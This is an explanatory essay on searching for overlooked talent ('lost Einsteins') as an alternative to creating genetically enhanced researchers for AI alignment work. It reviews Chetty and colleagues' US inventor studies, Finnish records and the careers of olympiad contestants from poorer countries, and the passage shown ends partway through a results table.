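# Finding lost Einsteins as an alternative to creating enhanced people for AI alignment research

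## The proposal to search for talent instead of creating it

Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some people in the field believe that the problem is too hard for its current researchers. They propose creating enhanced people, whose intelligence has been raised by deliberate biological means, most often by choosing or editing their genomes before birth. Others answer that many very able people already exist but never become researchers, because they grew up poor, in places with few opportunities, or without meeting anyone who does research. Talent search means finding these people and paying for their training and entry into research. It could run alongside enhancement or, if it worked well enough, make enhancement unnecessary.

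### Why alignment might lack exceptional people

A field can be short of people or short of ability, and the remedies differ. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, about seven of them on the OpenAI team working on aligning superhuman systems. Ordinary recruitment can fix a shortage of people.

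Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that recruitment would not be enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that putting a billion dollars into the field would produce mostly noise, because people in the field cannot tell real progress from the appearance of it. He thinks the field lacks the ability to notice fatal difficulties without having them pointed out, and he says he does not know how to train people to do this.

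Most sciences get by on patience and experiment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for about a decade and publishes as TsviBT, gives a reason why alignment would need rare ability instead (HIA is human intelligence amplification). Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but if the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI kills everyone, they get no second attempt and have to reach the right theory by thought alone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare today's researchers with alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves about what they knew. They give Einstein as a counterexample because he worked out general relativity from very little data.

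The argument depends heavily on the premise that the first serious failure is fatal. Someone who expects failures to be early, small and correctable has much less reason to think that alignment needs an Einstein. Benson-Tilsen claims only that "a significant portion" of alignment researchers agree that the problem is extremely difficult and that more resources barely help at the moment.

### The proposal to create enhanced people

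In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to see and correct their own errors well enough to solve alignment. They prefer this to handing the problem to AI systems because humans already have roughly human motives. They also say that AI development has to stop first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, appeals for scientists and funders. Benson-Tilsen prefers reprogenetics, which he defines in *New cause area* (2026) as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he aims for many people with cognitive ability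 seven standard deviations above the mean.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a trait varies. On the usual IQ scale, the mean is 100 and one SD is 15 points. On a normal curve, about one person in six scores 115 or higher, and about one in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is three SDs above the mean. Benson-Tilsen gives figures of one in a billion for six SDs and one in a trillion for seven, so probably none of the eight billion people now alive would reach seven.

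### The proposal to find people who already exist

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule make the case for searching for talent first. They studied contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils from all participating countries attempt the same six problems. They write that many geniuses from poor countries never get the chance to excel as teenagers. High-income countries hold about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 64 percent of the gold medallists in their data, which is about ten times as many per head as the rest of the world.

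The tenfold gap should be discounted somewhat. Each country may send at most six contestants, so India gets as many places as Luxembourg, and the contest would undercount talent in very populous countries even if all children had the same schooling. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect how much a country cares about olympiads. *The Talent Equation* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2025) counts three gold medallists from all of Africa and 86 from Romania, which is an implausible measure of how able African and Romanian children are.

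Neither economist was writing about AI safety. The claim that alignment research could recruit the people mathematics is losing, instead of waiting for enhanced people, is a further inference that needs its own support.

### "Lost Einsteins" and the economics of talent

The name "lost Einsteins" for these missing people comes from research on inventors. In *The Lifecycle of Inventors* (2016), a draft paper that linked American patent records to tax returns, Bell, Chetty and colleagues asked how many "lost Einsteins" unequal opportunity could be causing, and cited earlier work by the economist Murat Celik. In December 2017 the team released a new version, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, and Raj Chetty titled a set of slides about it *Lost Einsteins*. That month David Leonhardt of *The New York Times* singled out the phrase as the key one in a column that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted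 as *Today's Einsteins being thwarted by income gap* (2017). By 2022 the phrase was in common use, and Benjamin Jones included "the 'Lost Einsteins' question" as a topic in *Human Capital and Innovation* (2022), his teaching slides for a training course run by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation.

In this literature, a lost Einstein is a person who would have produced important inventions or research but never took up such work, for lack of exposure or opportunity. The 2016 draft covers more than 1.2 million people who applied for or received a patent, and hardly any of them are comparable to Einstein. Evidence that society loses many potential patent holders is therefore weaker evidence that it loses people of the highest ability, the kind Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want.

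A small research field, which Agarwal and Gaule call the economics of talent, has grown up around the phrase "lost Einsteins". They set out three questions for the field: how to identify talent, what support brilliant people need, and what society loses when it wastes their talent. They define talent as the capacity to solve novel problems efficiently in one's late teens, whether it is innate or comes from practice. This definition suits talent search because a programme that recruits seventeen-year-olds does not need to know where their ability came from. With Glenn Ellison, they organised the NBER's *Economics of Talent Meeting* (2024) and a second meeting in November 2025. Papers at the first meeting ranged from accelerated mathematics classes in American middle schools to the family origins of Nobel laureates.

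### Exposure, margins and additional researchers

Exposure is childhood contact with people who invent or do research, through family, neighbours or mentors. Bell and colleagues give the example of children who grow up in the San Francisco Bay Area. They are more likely than others to become inventors, even if they later live elsewhere, and they tend to choose fields in which the Bay Area is strong, such as software, over fields such as medical devices. Better schooling alone would not obviously steer them to software. Hardly any child, rich or poor, has a neighbour who works in alignment, because the field is so small and young.

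Economists also distinguish two margins on which talent can be lost. On the intensive margin, people already identified as able produce less research than they could, as when a girl wins a silver medal at the IMO but cannot afford to study abroad and becomes a bookkeeper. On the extensive margin, nobody ever develops or notices the ability, as when an equally gifted girl leaves school at twelve and never hears of the olympiad. In *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), Alex Tabarrok judged that the extensive loss is larger and that most potentially great mathematicians from poorer countries are lost long before any olympiad.

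These definitions follow Agarwal and Gaule. Bell and colleagues instead use the intensive margin to mean more output from existing inventors, through a research tax credit for example, and the extensive margin to mean more inventors. The medallist who became a bookkeeper is an intensive loss under Agarwal and Gaule's definitions but would be an extensive loss under Bell and colleagues'. Agarwal and Gaule's definitions suit talent search better because they distinguish people who have already been found from those who haven't.

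An additional researcher is one who would not have done the work without the programme. Suppose a foundation pays for ten scholarships at $50,000 each and all ten students become researchers. If seven of them would have found other funding, the foundation has added only three researchers, at about $167,000 each. The number added can be even lower. Agarwal and Gaule point out that when graduate schools and faculties have a limited number of places, newcomers may push others out, as happened to some American mathematicians when talented Russians arrived after the Soviet collapse. They still think this is worthwhile for the progress of mathematics if the newcomers are better. But the programme should then count only the difference in ability between the two people as its gain, not a whole additional researcher.

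### Three pools

The phrase "able people nobody has found or funded" covers at least three groups, and a programme that suits one can be useless for another.

Children who have not yet been trained are the largest group and the hardest to search. Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal, did not excel at mathematics when she started middle school in Tehran and preferred literature. A mathematics test might well have missed her then. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) describes how Iran was opening olympiad camps and university workshops for gifted pupils at the time, and within a few years she had won two IMO gold medals. Reaching children like her means building camps and training teachers for many pupils who will not become mathematicians, and then waiting well over a decade for those who do.

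Teenagers who have been identified as talented but lack money are far fewer, and contests have already done much of the searching. Agarwal and Gaule describe a sixteen-year-old from Mindanao in the southern Philippines, whom they call Kevin. He has entered local contests since he was ten, but he would have to travel two to three days by ferry to Manila to attend national olympiad training. A ticket and a scholarship cost little compared with a school system, and *Invisible Geniuses* says that targeted fellowships "would not be particularly expensive". The wait for useful research could still be long. Of the IMO contestants in that study who earned a doctorate in mathematics, 90 percent had it within 13 years of their last olympiad. Some people do useful research before they finish a doctorate, so 13 years is closer to the high end of the wait than to a typical one.

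Trained adults outside the field, such as physicists in finance or mathematicians without a post, could start soonest, perhaps after some months of reading and supervised work. They are expensive because they already earn salaries, and some are "lost" only from the standpoint of alignment, since a mathematician who changes fields leaves a gap in mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote that one cannot pay proven geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece and expect great alignment work, because many of them made their names in fields where results quickly show whether an idea is right. He gave better odds to real talents who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties.

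### What has to be true

For talent search to replace enhancement, and not merely help the field along, four claims have to hold together:

1. The people exist.
2. Somebody can find them.
3. Support changes what they do.
4. They are able enough, and they arrive in time.

Anyone who gave each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together a 24 percent chance. Whether talent search could "replace" enhancement depends mostly on the fourth claim. Talent search could add good researchers at a fair price, and so deserve its funding, without finding anyone as able as the people advocates of enhancement hope to create.

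Proving that lost Einsteins exist is harder than the medal counts suggest. When few people from poor families or countries become researchers, the cause could be lost opportunity, but it could also be differences in ability or preferences. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that some contestants from poorer countries may prefer careers that pay better.

Tests are an imperfect way to find talented people. Agarwal and Gaule note in *The Talent Equation* that standardised exams can miss unconventional reasoners, and many pupils in remote places never sit them. There is not yet good evidence that AI tools can spot hidden ability by analysing pupils' work. Testing for talent is harder in alignment than in mathematics. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a pupil can reach in a few hours, whereas people show the talent Yudkowsky describes by noticing a problem that nobody has posed.

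Support may also have no effect. When Agarwal and Gaule offered a free advanced course to some of the best young mathematicians in 44 countries, about half of those with a place barely took part. Even a scholar who flourishes thanks to a grant may go into pure mathematics, trading, or building more powerful AI instead of alignment research.

*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that a community of "non-upgraded" researchers with a hundred years to work would still settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution. If he is right, no search for talent among living people will be enough, however well it is run. But this is a guess about a research community, and it leaves open what the best people missing from that community could do. Living people also have an advantage in timing. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an enhanced child would start doing research 15 to 20 years after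 birth, so a ten-year-old alive today has a head start of ten years, plus however long the technology takes to arrive.

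## Tax and patent records on who becomes an inventor

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, a 2017 working paper that Chetty and colleagues revised and published as an article in 2019, is the largest attempt to separate lost opportunity from differences in ability and taste. They linked parents' tax returns to their children's later patents, and concluded that America has many lost Einsteins because of a lack of exposure to innovation. The gaps in patenting between rich and poor children are large and not in much doubt. How much of the gap exposure explains is harder to establish, and their answer relies on a comparison between types of patent.

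### Linking patents to childhoods

American patent records contain inventors' names and home towns but not their ages, sex or parents. Chetty and colleagues collected 1.7 million patents that US residents received between 1996 and 2014, and 1.6 million applications from 2001 to 2012. They counted everyone listed as an inventor, including employees whose company owned the patent. They searched federal tax records for each inventor's name, city and state, and found 88 percent of them. The rest had common names, spelling errors in their records, or different addresses on their patents and tax forms.

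To find a child's parents, they looked for the first adults to claim the child as a dependant on a tax return, and they averaged those adults' household income over the years 1996 to 2000. For children who had attended public schools in New York City they also had test scores from grades three to eight. They ended up with three samples:

| Sample | People | Inventors among them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
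| All inventors found in the tax records | about 1.2 million | all | careers, incomes, share of women |
| Children born 1980–84, with their parents | 16.4 million | 34,973 | family income, neighbourhoods, colleges |
| New York public school pupils born 1979–85 | about 430,000 | 452 | test scores, race |

Members of the second sample were at most 34 when the patent records ended, and the most common age for filing a patent is 38, so the inventors in it mostly started early. As a check, the economists followed about 11,000 people born in 1971 and 1972 up to the age of 40 and found a similar relationship with parental income, though that group included only 131 inventors. The small numbers matter most for the New York sample, because all the study's evidence on childhood ability comes from those 452 people.

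### The gaps by income, race and sex

Eight of every 1,000 children whose parents were in the top 1 percent of incomes had become inventors by 2014, ten times the rate among children of parents below the median. Even among well-off families, the rate is 22 percent higher at the 99th percentile of parental income than at the 95th. Nearly all families at the 95th percentile can pay for a computer or a science degree, so Chetty and colleagues doubt that money alone explains the pattern.

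Children of the top 1 percent of earners were also 27 times as likely as children of below-median earners to reach the top 1 percent themselves. Some of what keeps poor children out of inventing must therefore also keep them out of other lucrative careers, where growing up near inventors would hardly matter.

Among the New York pupils, 3.3 of every 1,000 Asian children became inventors, compared with 1.6 white, 0.5 Black and 0.2 Hispanic children. Family income accounts for about half of the gap between Black and white pupils. It cannot explain the higher rate among Asian pupils, because their parents earned less on average than white parents. Women made up 18 percent of inventors born in 1980, up from 7 percent of those born in 1940, a pace at which it would take another 118 years to reach parity with men.

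### How much school scores explain

Poorer children might invent less because they are less able to by the time they start school. Chetty and colleagues tested this with maths scores from third grade, when pupils are eight or nine. English scores did not improve predictions of who became an inventor once maths scores were included. In New York, 1.93 of every 1,000 pupils from the top fifth of family incomes became inventors, compared with 0.52 of every 1,000 other pupils. The richer pupils had scored 0.65 standard deviations higher in maths on average.

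The economists then calculated how often the poorer pupils would have become inventors if they had had the richer pupils' scores. They sorted all the pupils into 20 bands by score, took the poorer pupils' rate of inventing in each band, and weighted the bands by the number of richer pupils in them. This raised the poorer pupils' calculated rate from 0.52 to 0.96 per 1,000. Equal scores would close 31 percent of the gap of 1.41 per 1,000, and the richer pupils would still become inventors twice as often.

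The richer pupils' rate of inventing rose steeply with their scores, while the poorer pupils' rate barely rose. Chetty and colleagues conclude that becoming an inventor in America takes both high ability and a high-income family. But the "high-income" pupils here, the top fifth, were roughly those from families above the national median, since more than three quarters of the city's pupils came from families below it. The New York scores therefore cannot show why children from the top 1 percent have a much larger advantage.

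The share of the gap that test scores explain grows by about 3.2 percentage points a year and reaches 48 percent by eighth grade. Extending that trend back to birth, the economists estimate that ability at birth would explain only 5.7 percent of the gap, and they suggest that poorer children start out nearly level and then fall behind at school. The estimate for birth deserves little weight, because it assumes the same steady growth over eight years in which no child took a test.

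Another explanation, which Chetty and colleagues acknowledge, is that tests may get better at measuring lasting ability as children grow up. *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay about New York's Hunter College Elementary School, which selects kindergartners by IQ, argues that no simple test at that age can accurately pick out the adults who will have extremely high IQs. Hunter's high school, which can use adolescents' more predictive scores, has a much better record of later achievement. The problem should be milder for third-graders than for kindergartners, but it does not disappear.

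Noise in the test could produce a twofold gap in invention between pupils with identical scores and identical opportunities. Suppose 70 percent of the variation in third-grade scores reflects lasting ability and the rest is luck or uneven development. Two pupils, one from the poorer group and one from the richer, both score 2 SDs above the poorer group's average, and the richer group's average is 0.65 SD higher. The best guess of each pupil's lasting ability lies 30 percent of the way back towards their own group's average, which gives 1.4 for the poorer pupil and 1.6 for the richer one. If inventing required a lasting ability of at least 2, and both groups followed bell curves of the same width, this small difference would mean that about 19 percent of the richer pupils with that score would qualify, compared with about 10 percent of the poorer ones.

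However, noise in the scores does not fit the New York results well as the only explanation. If it were, poorer pupils' chances of inventing would also have climbed steeply with their scores, but they hardly climbed. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the poorer group included only about half of the 452 inventors, or roughly ten for each band of scores. Early scores can also mislead in the other direction. If poverty has already lowered a child's score by the age of eight, comparing children with equal scores attributes some of poverty's effect to ability.

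### The argument from technology classes

Test scores could not settle the matter, so Chetty and colleagues looked for a pattern that differences in inborn ability could not easily produce. They first compared children whose fathers were inventors with other children. Of every 1,000 children of inventors, 18 became inventors, against 2 of every 1,000 other children. Excluding children who share a patent with their father lowers the 18 to 13.7. Genes, money and conversation at home could all contribute to this difference.

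The US patent office sorts patents into 445 narrow technology classes. Modulators and oscillators have separate classes, for example, as do synthetic and natural resins. The economists measured how close two classes are by how often the same people invent in both. The class closest to "pulse or digital communications" was demodulators, followed by modulators. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in exactly their father's class, and fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the class closest to it. If inherited ability alone explained this, inventors' children would be spread across neighbouring classes, because a child who inherits a gift for electronics should be about as good at demodulators as at digital communications.

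In the formal version, a child patents in a class if *a* + *be* is greater than zero, where *a* is the child's ability in that class, *e* is 1 if the father has patented there and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the effect of exposure. Ability and exposure may go together across broad fields, since an engineer's daughter may well have inherited a talent for engineering. The argument requires only that, between two nearly identical classes, a child's relative ability is unrelated to which of the two the father worked in. The sudden drop in the child's patenting rate outside the father's own class then measures *b*.

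On this reasoning, having an inventor for a father adds at least 0.78 inventors per 1,000 children. Chetty and colleagues describe this as an increase of at least 35 percent, because the average rate in the sample is 2.1 per 1,000. The 0.78 attributed to exposure through the class comparison is about a fifteenth of the total difference between inventors' children and other children, which is 11.7 per 1,000 excluding shared patents. Exposure may explain much of the rest, and so may genes and money.

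Few children can have an inventor for a parent, so the economists next studied people whose influence a programme might more easily imitate. They first looked at the father's industry, leaving out children whose own parents were inventors. Children whose fathers worked in an industry with a patent rate one standard deviation higher were 25 percent more likely to become inventors. These children also tended to patent in the same technology classes as their fathers' colleagues. The link with the colleagues' patents was 85 percent weaker in the ten nearest classes than in the same class.

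To study the influence of neighbours, the economists divided the country into 741 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. Among the 100 largest zones, the patent rate of adults correlated at 0.75 with the share of local children who became inventors. Children from the San Jose area, which includes Silicon Valley, were the most likely to invent. Many of them stay and find jobs there, which could explain the pattern without any effect of childhood. So Chetty and colleagues compared people who had left their childhood zone and now lived in the same place, and found that the childhood zone still predicted inventing almost as well. People who grew up in the Bay Area were especially likely to patent software, and people who grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices.

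The results for girls are the hardest to explain by anything other than exposure to inventors. Girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up among female inventors, but the number of male inventors nearby made no clear difference to them. Boys' chances rose with the number of male inventors. School quality doesn't easily explain this pattern, because good local schools would help both sexes. Inherited ability would explain it only if talents were specific both to a type of technology and to one sex. Chetty and colleagues estimate that the gender gap would shrink by 55 percent if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones.

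Their best-known estimate is that growing up in an area at the 75th percentile for inventing, such as Austin, instead of one at the 25th, such as New Orleans, would raise a child's chance of becoming an inventor by at least 17 percent and perhaps by as much as 50 percent. The range matches their finding that at least 35 percent of the association between area and inventing is causal, since 17 is about 35 percent of 50. The absolute effect is small, because only about 2 in 1,000 children become inventors to start with. Moving 1,000 children would add at most about one inventor by their early thirties. A programme that gave exposure to everybody would mostly reach people who would never invent anything.

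### Whether people invent, or only what they invent

A comparison between technology classes can find a strong effect of exposure even if exposure doesn't increase the number of inventors. Suppose two towns each have five children who will become inventors whatever happens. One town makes amplifiers, the other makes antennas, and the children go into the local trade. The comparison would find a strong effect because the children's fields match their towns' industries, although each town would have had five inventors anyway.

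Chetty and colleagues present their figures as minimums because they count only inventions in the same class as the adults'. But the figures are minimums only if the children who followed adults into a class would otherwise have invented nothing. The formula above treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it ignores the possibility that someone who invents amplifiers would otherwise have invented antennas.

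If exposure mainly shuffled people between similar patent classes, growing up among antenna inventors should make a child less likely to patent amplifiers. Instead, the estimated effects of exposure to other classes are close to zero. That is fairly good evidence against shuffling between similar classes, though it would be almost impossible to detect if exposure drew one or two people from each of hundreds of distant classes. The comparison of people who had left their childhood area and the first of the results for girls also bear on this, because they measure whether people invented at all.

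Chetty and colleagues also report in the 2019 article that children whose families moved to a high-innovation area while they were young were more likely to become inventors. This finding again concerns the number of inventors, not their choice of field. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because parents who take a small child to Silicon Valley may differ from parents who don't, but it would be odd if selection explained all these results. Exposure very probably creates some inventors. The 17 percent is a plausible estimate of how many, but the true figure could be lower.

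For alignment research, an effect on what people work on would be useful in itself. A field with a few hundred people could gain a lot if contact with alignment researchers redirected students who were going to do research anyway, although those students would not be lost Einsteins.

### Inherited ability

The class comparison leaves up to 65 percent of the association between neighbourhoods and inventing unexplained, and inherited ability could account for some of that. If employers pay more for ability, and parents pass on part of their ability through their genes, the children of high earners will on average be more able than other children. The difference could be especially large for children of the very highest earners, the small group in which the rate of inventing rises fastest with parents' income.

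The strength of this effect depends partly on the heritability of ability, meaning the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* reviews a long dispute over whether those estimates are too high. The molecular geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks twin studies either overstate heritability two- to threefold or measure something other than the direct effect of a person's own genes, because DNA studies have found much lower heritability. If Gusev is right, inherited ability can explain less of the gap between rich and poor children than twin studies allow. Even high heritability would not show that the gap is genetic, since differences within a group can be largely genetic while the difference between two groups comes from their environments.

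Chetty and colleagues also looked at the ten colleges whose students were most likely to become inventors, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where more than 12 percent of students apply for a patent by their early thirties. At these ten colleges, 7.1 percent of students from the top 1 percent of families by income became inventors, compared with 4.0 percent of students from below the median. This gap is less than twofold, compared with tenfold in the country as a whole. They argue that if poorer people were more afraid of risk, or could not raise money for their inventions, the gap would persist among graduates of the same college. The causes of the gap must therefore mostly act before college.

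That seems right, but it is not evidence for exposure over ability. Colleges like MIT select for ability, so their poor and rich students should be far more alike in ability than poor and rich children in general. The gap should therefore shrink at MIT even if ability explains the national gap. The result supports a more practical conclusion, that poorer students who reach such a college invent at more than half the rate of the richest.

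### Minor patents and missing stars

Patents are a crude measure of important work. The median inventor in the full sample applied for one patent and received one citation. Many patents protect small improvements, and firms file some mainly to defend themselves against competitors. Advances in mathematics or alignment theory seldom lead to a patent.

Chetty and colleagues reply that trivial patents filed by rich children do not explain the gap. They found that the chance of being in the top 5 percent of inventors born in the same year, ranked by total citations, rises with parental income in much the same way as the chance of becoming an inventor at all.

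Chetty and colleagues found that inventors from poorer families, female inventors, and Black and Hispanic inventors had similar or lower incomes than other inventors, and were no more likely to have highly cited patents. If these groups had faced a barrier that only the most promising found worth overcoming, such as a high cost of entry, those who became inventors should have been better than other inventors on average. Lack of exposure fits the finding better, and the claim about lost Einsteins depends on it, because people who never hear of inventing as a career will not take it up, however gifted they are.

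The inference assumes that the groups have the same spread of ability. If poorer children had somewhat less ability on average by adulthood, for whatever reason, their inventors could be no better than others even if they faced a barrier. The economists also concede that discrimination might produce the same result by both keeping people out and holding back those who get in. They maintain that some stars are missing either way. They define a star as someone with enough citations in their early thirties, which about one child in 9,400 achieves. The ability that advocates of enhancement want is far rarer.

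Chetty and colleagues conclude from these results that exposing more women, minorities and poorer children to invention may increase innovation more than cutting taxes would. In their simple model, the share of people who become inventors equals the share with exposure multiplied by the share whose ability is high enough to make inventing pay. Doubling the share with exposure doubles the number of inventors at every level of ability. A tax cut only attracts people whose expected earnings from inventing were just too low, since someone who expects to earn a million dollars a year from inventions would invent anyway. But much of the conclusion follows from the model's assumption that people without exposure never invent.

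Chetty and colleagues acknowledge two other limits in the working paper. They offer no guidance on whether any particular programme would work, and trials would have to test whether an internship or a mentor can substitute for growing up in San Jose. They also say that they have no evidence that talent is misallocated, because they did not study whether society would be better off if people chose other careers, for example if a woman who became an excellent surgeon had become a great inventor instead.

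The study suggests where such a programme could look. Children who scored below the 90th percentile in third-grade maths seldom became inventors, even if they were white, male and well-off. It therefore recommends concentrating on high scorers from poorer families, who have the most to gain. Searching only among them would be much cheaper than trying to reach every child, but it would miss late developers.

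### What the quadrupling figure assumes

Chetty and colleagues estimate that white men from the richest fifth of families are 4.06 times as likely to patent as the average American. If women, minorities and poorer children invented at the same rate as these men, the country would have four times as many inventors. This figure is often cited as the amount of talent that America is losing, but it estimates that loss only if all these groups have the same ability and, given the same upbringing, would want to invent equally often.

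A good part of the 4.06 figure reflects the gap between men and women rather than poverty. Men are about 82 percent of the inventors born around 1980, so they patent at about 1.64 times the average rate. Dividing 4.06 by 1.64 leaves a factor of about 2.5 for family income and race. If the share of the gap that maths scores explain in New York held nationally, and if it all reflected real ability, removing it would reduce the 2.5 to about 2.0 using third-grade scores or 1.8 using eighth-grade scores. These numbers are rough, but a doubling is easier to defend than a quadrupling as the possible gain from giving poorer and minority children better opportunities.

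Even doubling the number of inventors would require enough good projects for the newcomers. About 70 percent of patents come from people at companies with more than 100 employees, and these companies would have to hire twice as many inventors. Using richer white men as the benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary. Asian pupils in New York invented at twice the rate of white pupils, so there is no particular reason to treat richer white men's rate as the most a group can achieve.

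### The same gap in Finland

*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) links Finnish census records to European patent applications for 1.45 million people born between the 1950s and 1981, of whom 9,844 were inventors. Children of the highest earners were about ten times as likely to invent as children of the lowest earners, as in the United States. If money were the main obstacle, the gap should be much smaller in Finland, which has low inequality and free universities.

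Parents' education explained much of this. Only 6 percent of the sample had a parent with a master's degree, but 19 percent of the male inventors and 24 percent of the female inventors did. When Aghion and colleagues compared people whose mothers had the same level and field of education, the steep rise in inventing at the top of the income scale became much flatter. Matching on fathers' education had a smaller effect. In Finland, parents' high income seems to predict inventing largely because high earners tend to be graduates.

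Graduates might still pass on ability through their genes. To separate this from the effect of the degree, Aghion and colleagues used the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university in the year the parent turned 19. Finland was opening new universities in those decades, and chance played a large part in the political decisions about where to put them. A parent who turned 19 just after a university opened nearby could get a degree more easily than an equally able parent who turned 19 shortly before. If the distance affected the next generation only through the parent's degree, comparing the children of such parents shows the degree's effect.

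In the whole population, people with a parent who held a master's degree were 1.6 percentage points more likely to become inventors, against an average chance of 0.67 percent. When Aghion and colleagues used distance to estimate the effect of a parent's degree, they got 3.3 points, or 5.1 points using only the mother's distance. This method removes the genetic advantage, so if graduates' children invented more mainly because of their genes, the estimate should have been below 1.6 points, but it was at least twice that. One reason may be that the method measures the effect only in families where distance decided whether a parent took a degree, and those families may have had more to gain than most.

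Distance to a new university may also have affected the children directly, since many of the parents must have stayed nearby and raised them close to its laboratories and the firms that settled around it. Aghion and colleagues controlled for the education and incomes of the parents' generation in each municipality, but the children could still have benefited from living there. If so, the Finnish figures would reflect something closer to the exposure effect that Chetty and colleagues found in the United States than to an effect of parents' schooling.

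Finland's records include a much better guide to adult ability than New York's maths test at age eight, because the Finnish army tests most young men at about the age of 20. Aghion and colleagues had these results for men born from 1961 onwards. They used the visuospatial part, a set of pattern puzzles, because schooling seems to affect it less than the verbal and numerical parts. The effect of parents' education was similar in this group, which is useful evidence that the advantage of having educated parents is not due only to general intelligence. Pattern puzzles may miss other inherited traits that matter to an inventor, such as persistence or curiosity.

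Both studies find that family background has a large effect on who invents, which measured ability does not fully explain, but they emphasise different reasons for it. Chetty and colleagues stress contact with inventors, which is specific to a technology. Educated parents might provide that, but they also help with homework, choose schools, and expect their children to go to university. Citing an earlier version of the Finnish work, Chetty and colleagues suggest that educated parents expose their children to more science. Older American evidence points towards general schooling instead. According to Aghion and colleagues, Akcigit and others found that in about 1940 a father's income strongly predicted whether his child would invent, but not once they accounted for the child's own education.

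Schools seem able to change the pattern. Around 1970 Finland began to replace a system that sorted children into different kinds of school with comprehensive schools for everyone. Aghion and colleagues found that among children who went through the new schools, parents' education had a markedly weaker effect on who became an inventor, and they believe the reform reduced the number of "lost Einsteins and Marie Curies". The finding does not quite establish that, because the effect could also have weakened if graduates' children started to invent less. But it suggests that earlier schooling was holding some able Finns back. Free university tuition had evidently not been enough, which is discouraging for any talent search that plans to offer only scholarships.

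Nearly everyone in these records grew up in a rich country. Chetty and colleagues left out people who were not US citizens in 2013 because they could not measure the family income of people who immigrated as adults. A poor child in New York could at least attend school for free until eighteen and live in the same city as thousands of scientists. Children in much of the world have neither advantage, and the loss of potential inventors among them could well be greater than American or Finnish tax records can show.

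## What became of mathematical olympiad contestants from poorer countries

It is hard to tell how much talent poorer countries lose because few measures of ability are comparable across countries, though olympiad scores come close. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries were less than half as likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics as contestants from rich countries with the same score. It is less clear how much of this gap is wasted talent and how much of it emigration could close.

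### What an olympiad score measures

Contestants must be under 20 and not yet at university. They have two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points. The problems are extremely hard but require no university mathematics. In a longer working paper from 2018, Agarwal and Gaule retell the story of a 1988 problem that nobody on the Australian problem committee could solve. When the committee sent it to four of the country's best number theorists, they failed to solve it in six hours, but eleven contestants gave perfect solutions.

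Because everyone in a given year sits the same exam, a Vietnamese contestant's 25 points mean much the same as a French contestant's. The exam's difficulty varies from year to year, so Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants only with others from the same year. Some national teams are much harder to get into than others, but this matters less when comparing contestants with equal scores.

The researchers looked up each contestant in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians and their doctorates, and in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical papers and citations. For the 2,272 who won medals, they also searched the web for current jobs. A volunteer database might miss doctorates from poor countries, which would create a false gap between contestants from poor and rich countries. But the researchers came across only a handful of people missing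 from the database who had published mathematics or held a mathematics post, and most were from rich countries.

Contestants scored 16 out of 42 on average, and each additional point raised their chance of earning a mathematics doctorate by about one percentage point. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later careers. But scores alone explain only about 8 percent of the variation in doctorates, papers and citations.

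Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants who had just reached the threshold for a medal, or for a better medal, had almost the same later careers as those who had just missed it. The medal itself therefore seems to explain little of high scorers' later success, whether by giving them confidence or by getting them into a better university, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small benefit.

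IMO gold medallists who took a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the comparison to 126 scientific prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won at least one of these prizes, compared with one in 862 graduates of the California Institute of Technology, which had the highest rate of ten leading universities. Former IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, which is some evidence that their ability carries over to other fields. Because this small group contains so many exceptional researchers, losing even a few dozen members could matter.

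### Fewer mathematicians at the same score

Agarwal and Gaule sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups for 2000. Their regression predicts a contestant's doctorate, papers or citations from the contestant's score, olympiad year and country's income group. The figure for each income group is therefore the average difference between its contestants and those from high-income countries with the same score in the same year.

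| Outcome | Average, high-income | Gap, low-income | Gap, lower-middle | Gap, upper-middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 26.3% | −15.2 points | −10.1 points | −4.0 points |
| Doctorate from a top-ten school | 8.0% | −3.1 points | −2.2 points | −2.5 points |
| Log of (1 + papers) | 0.531 | −0.337 | −0.194 | −0.083 |
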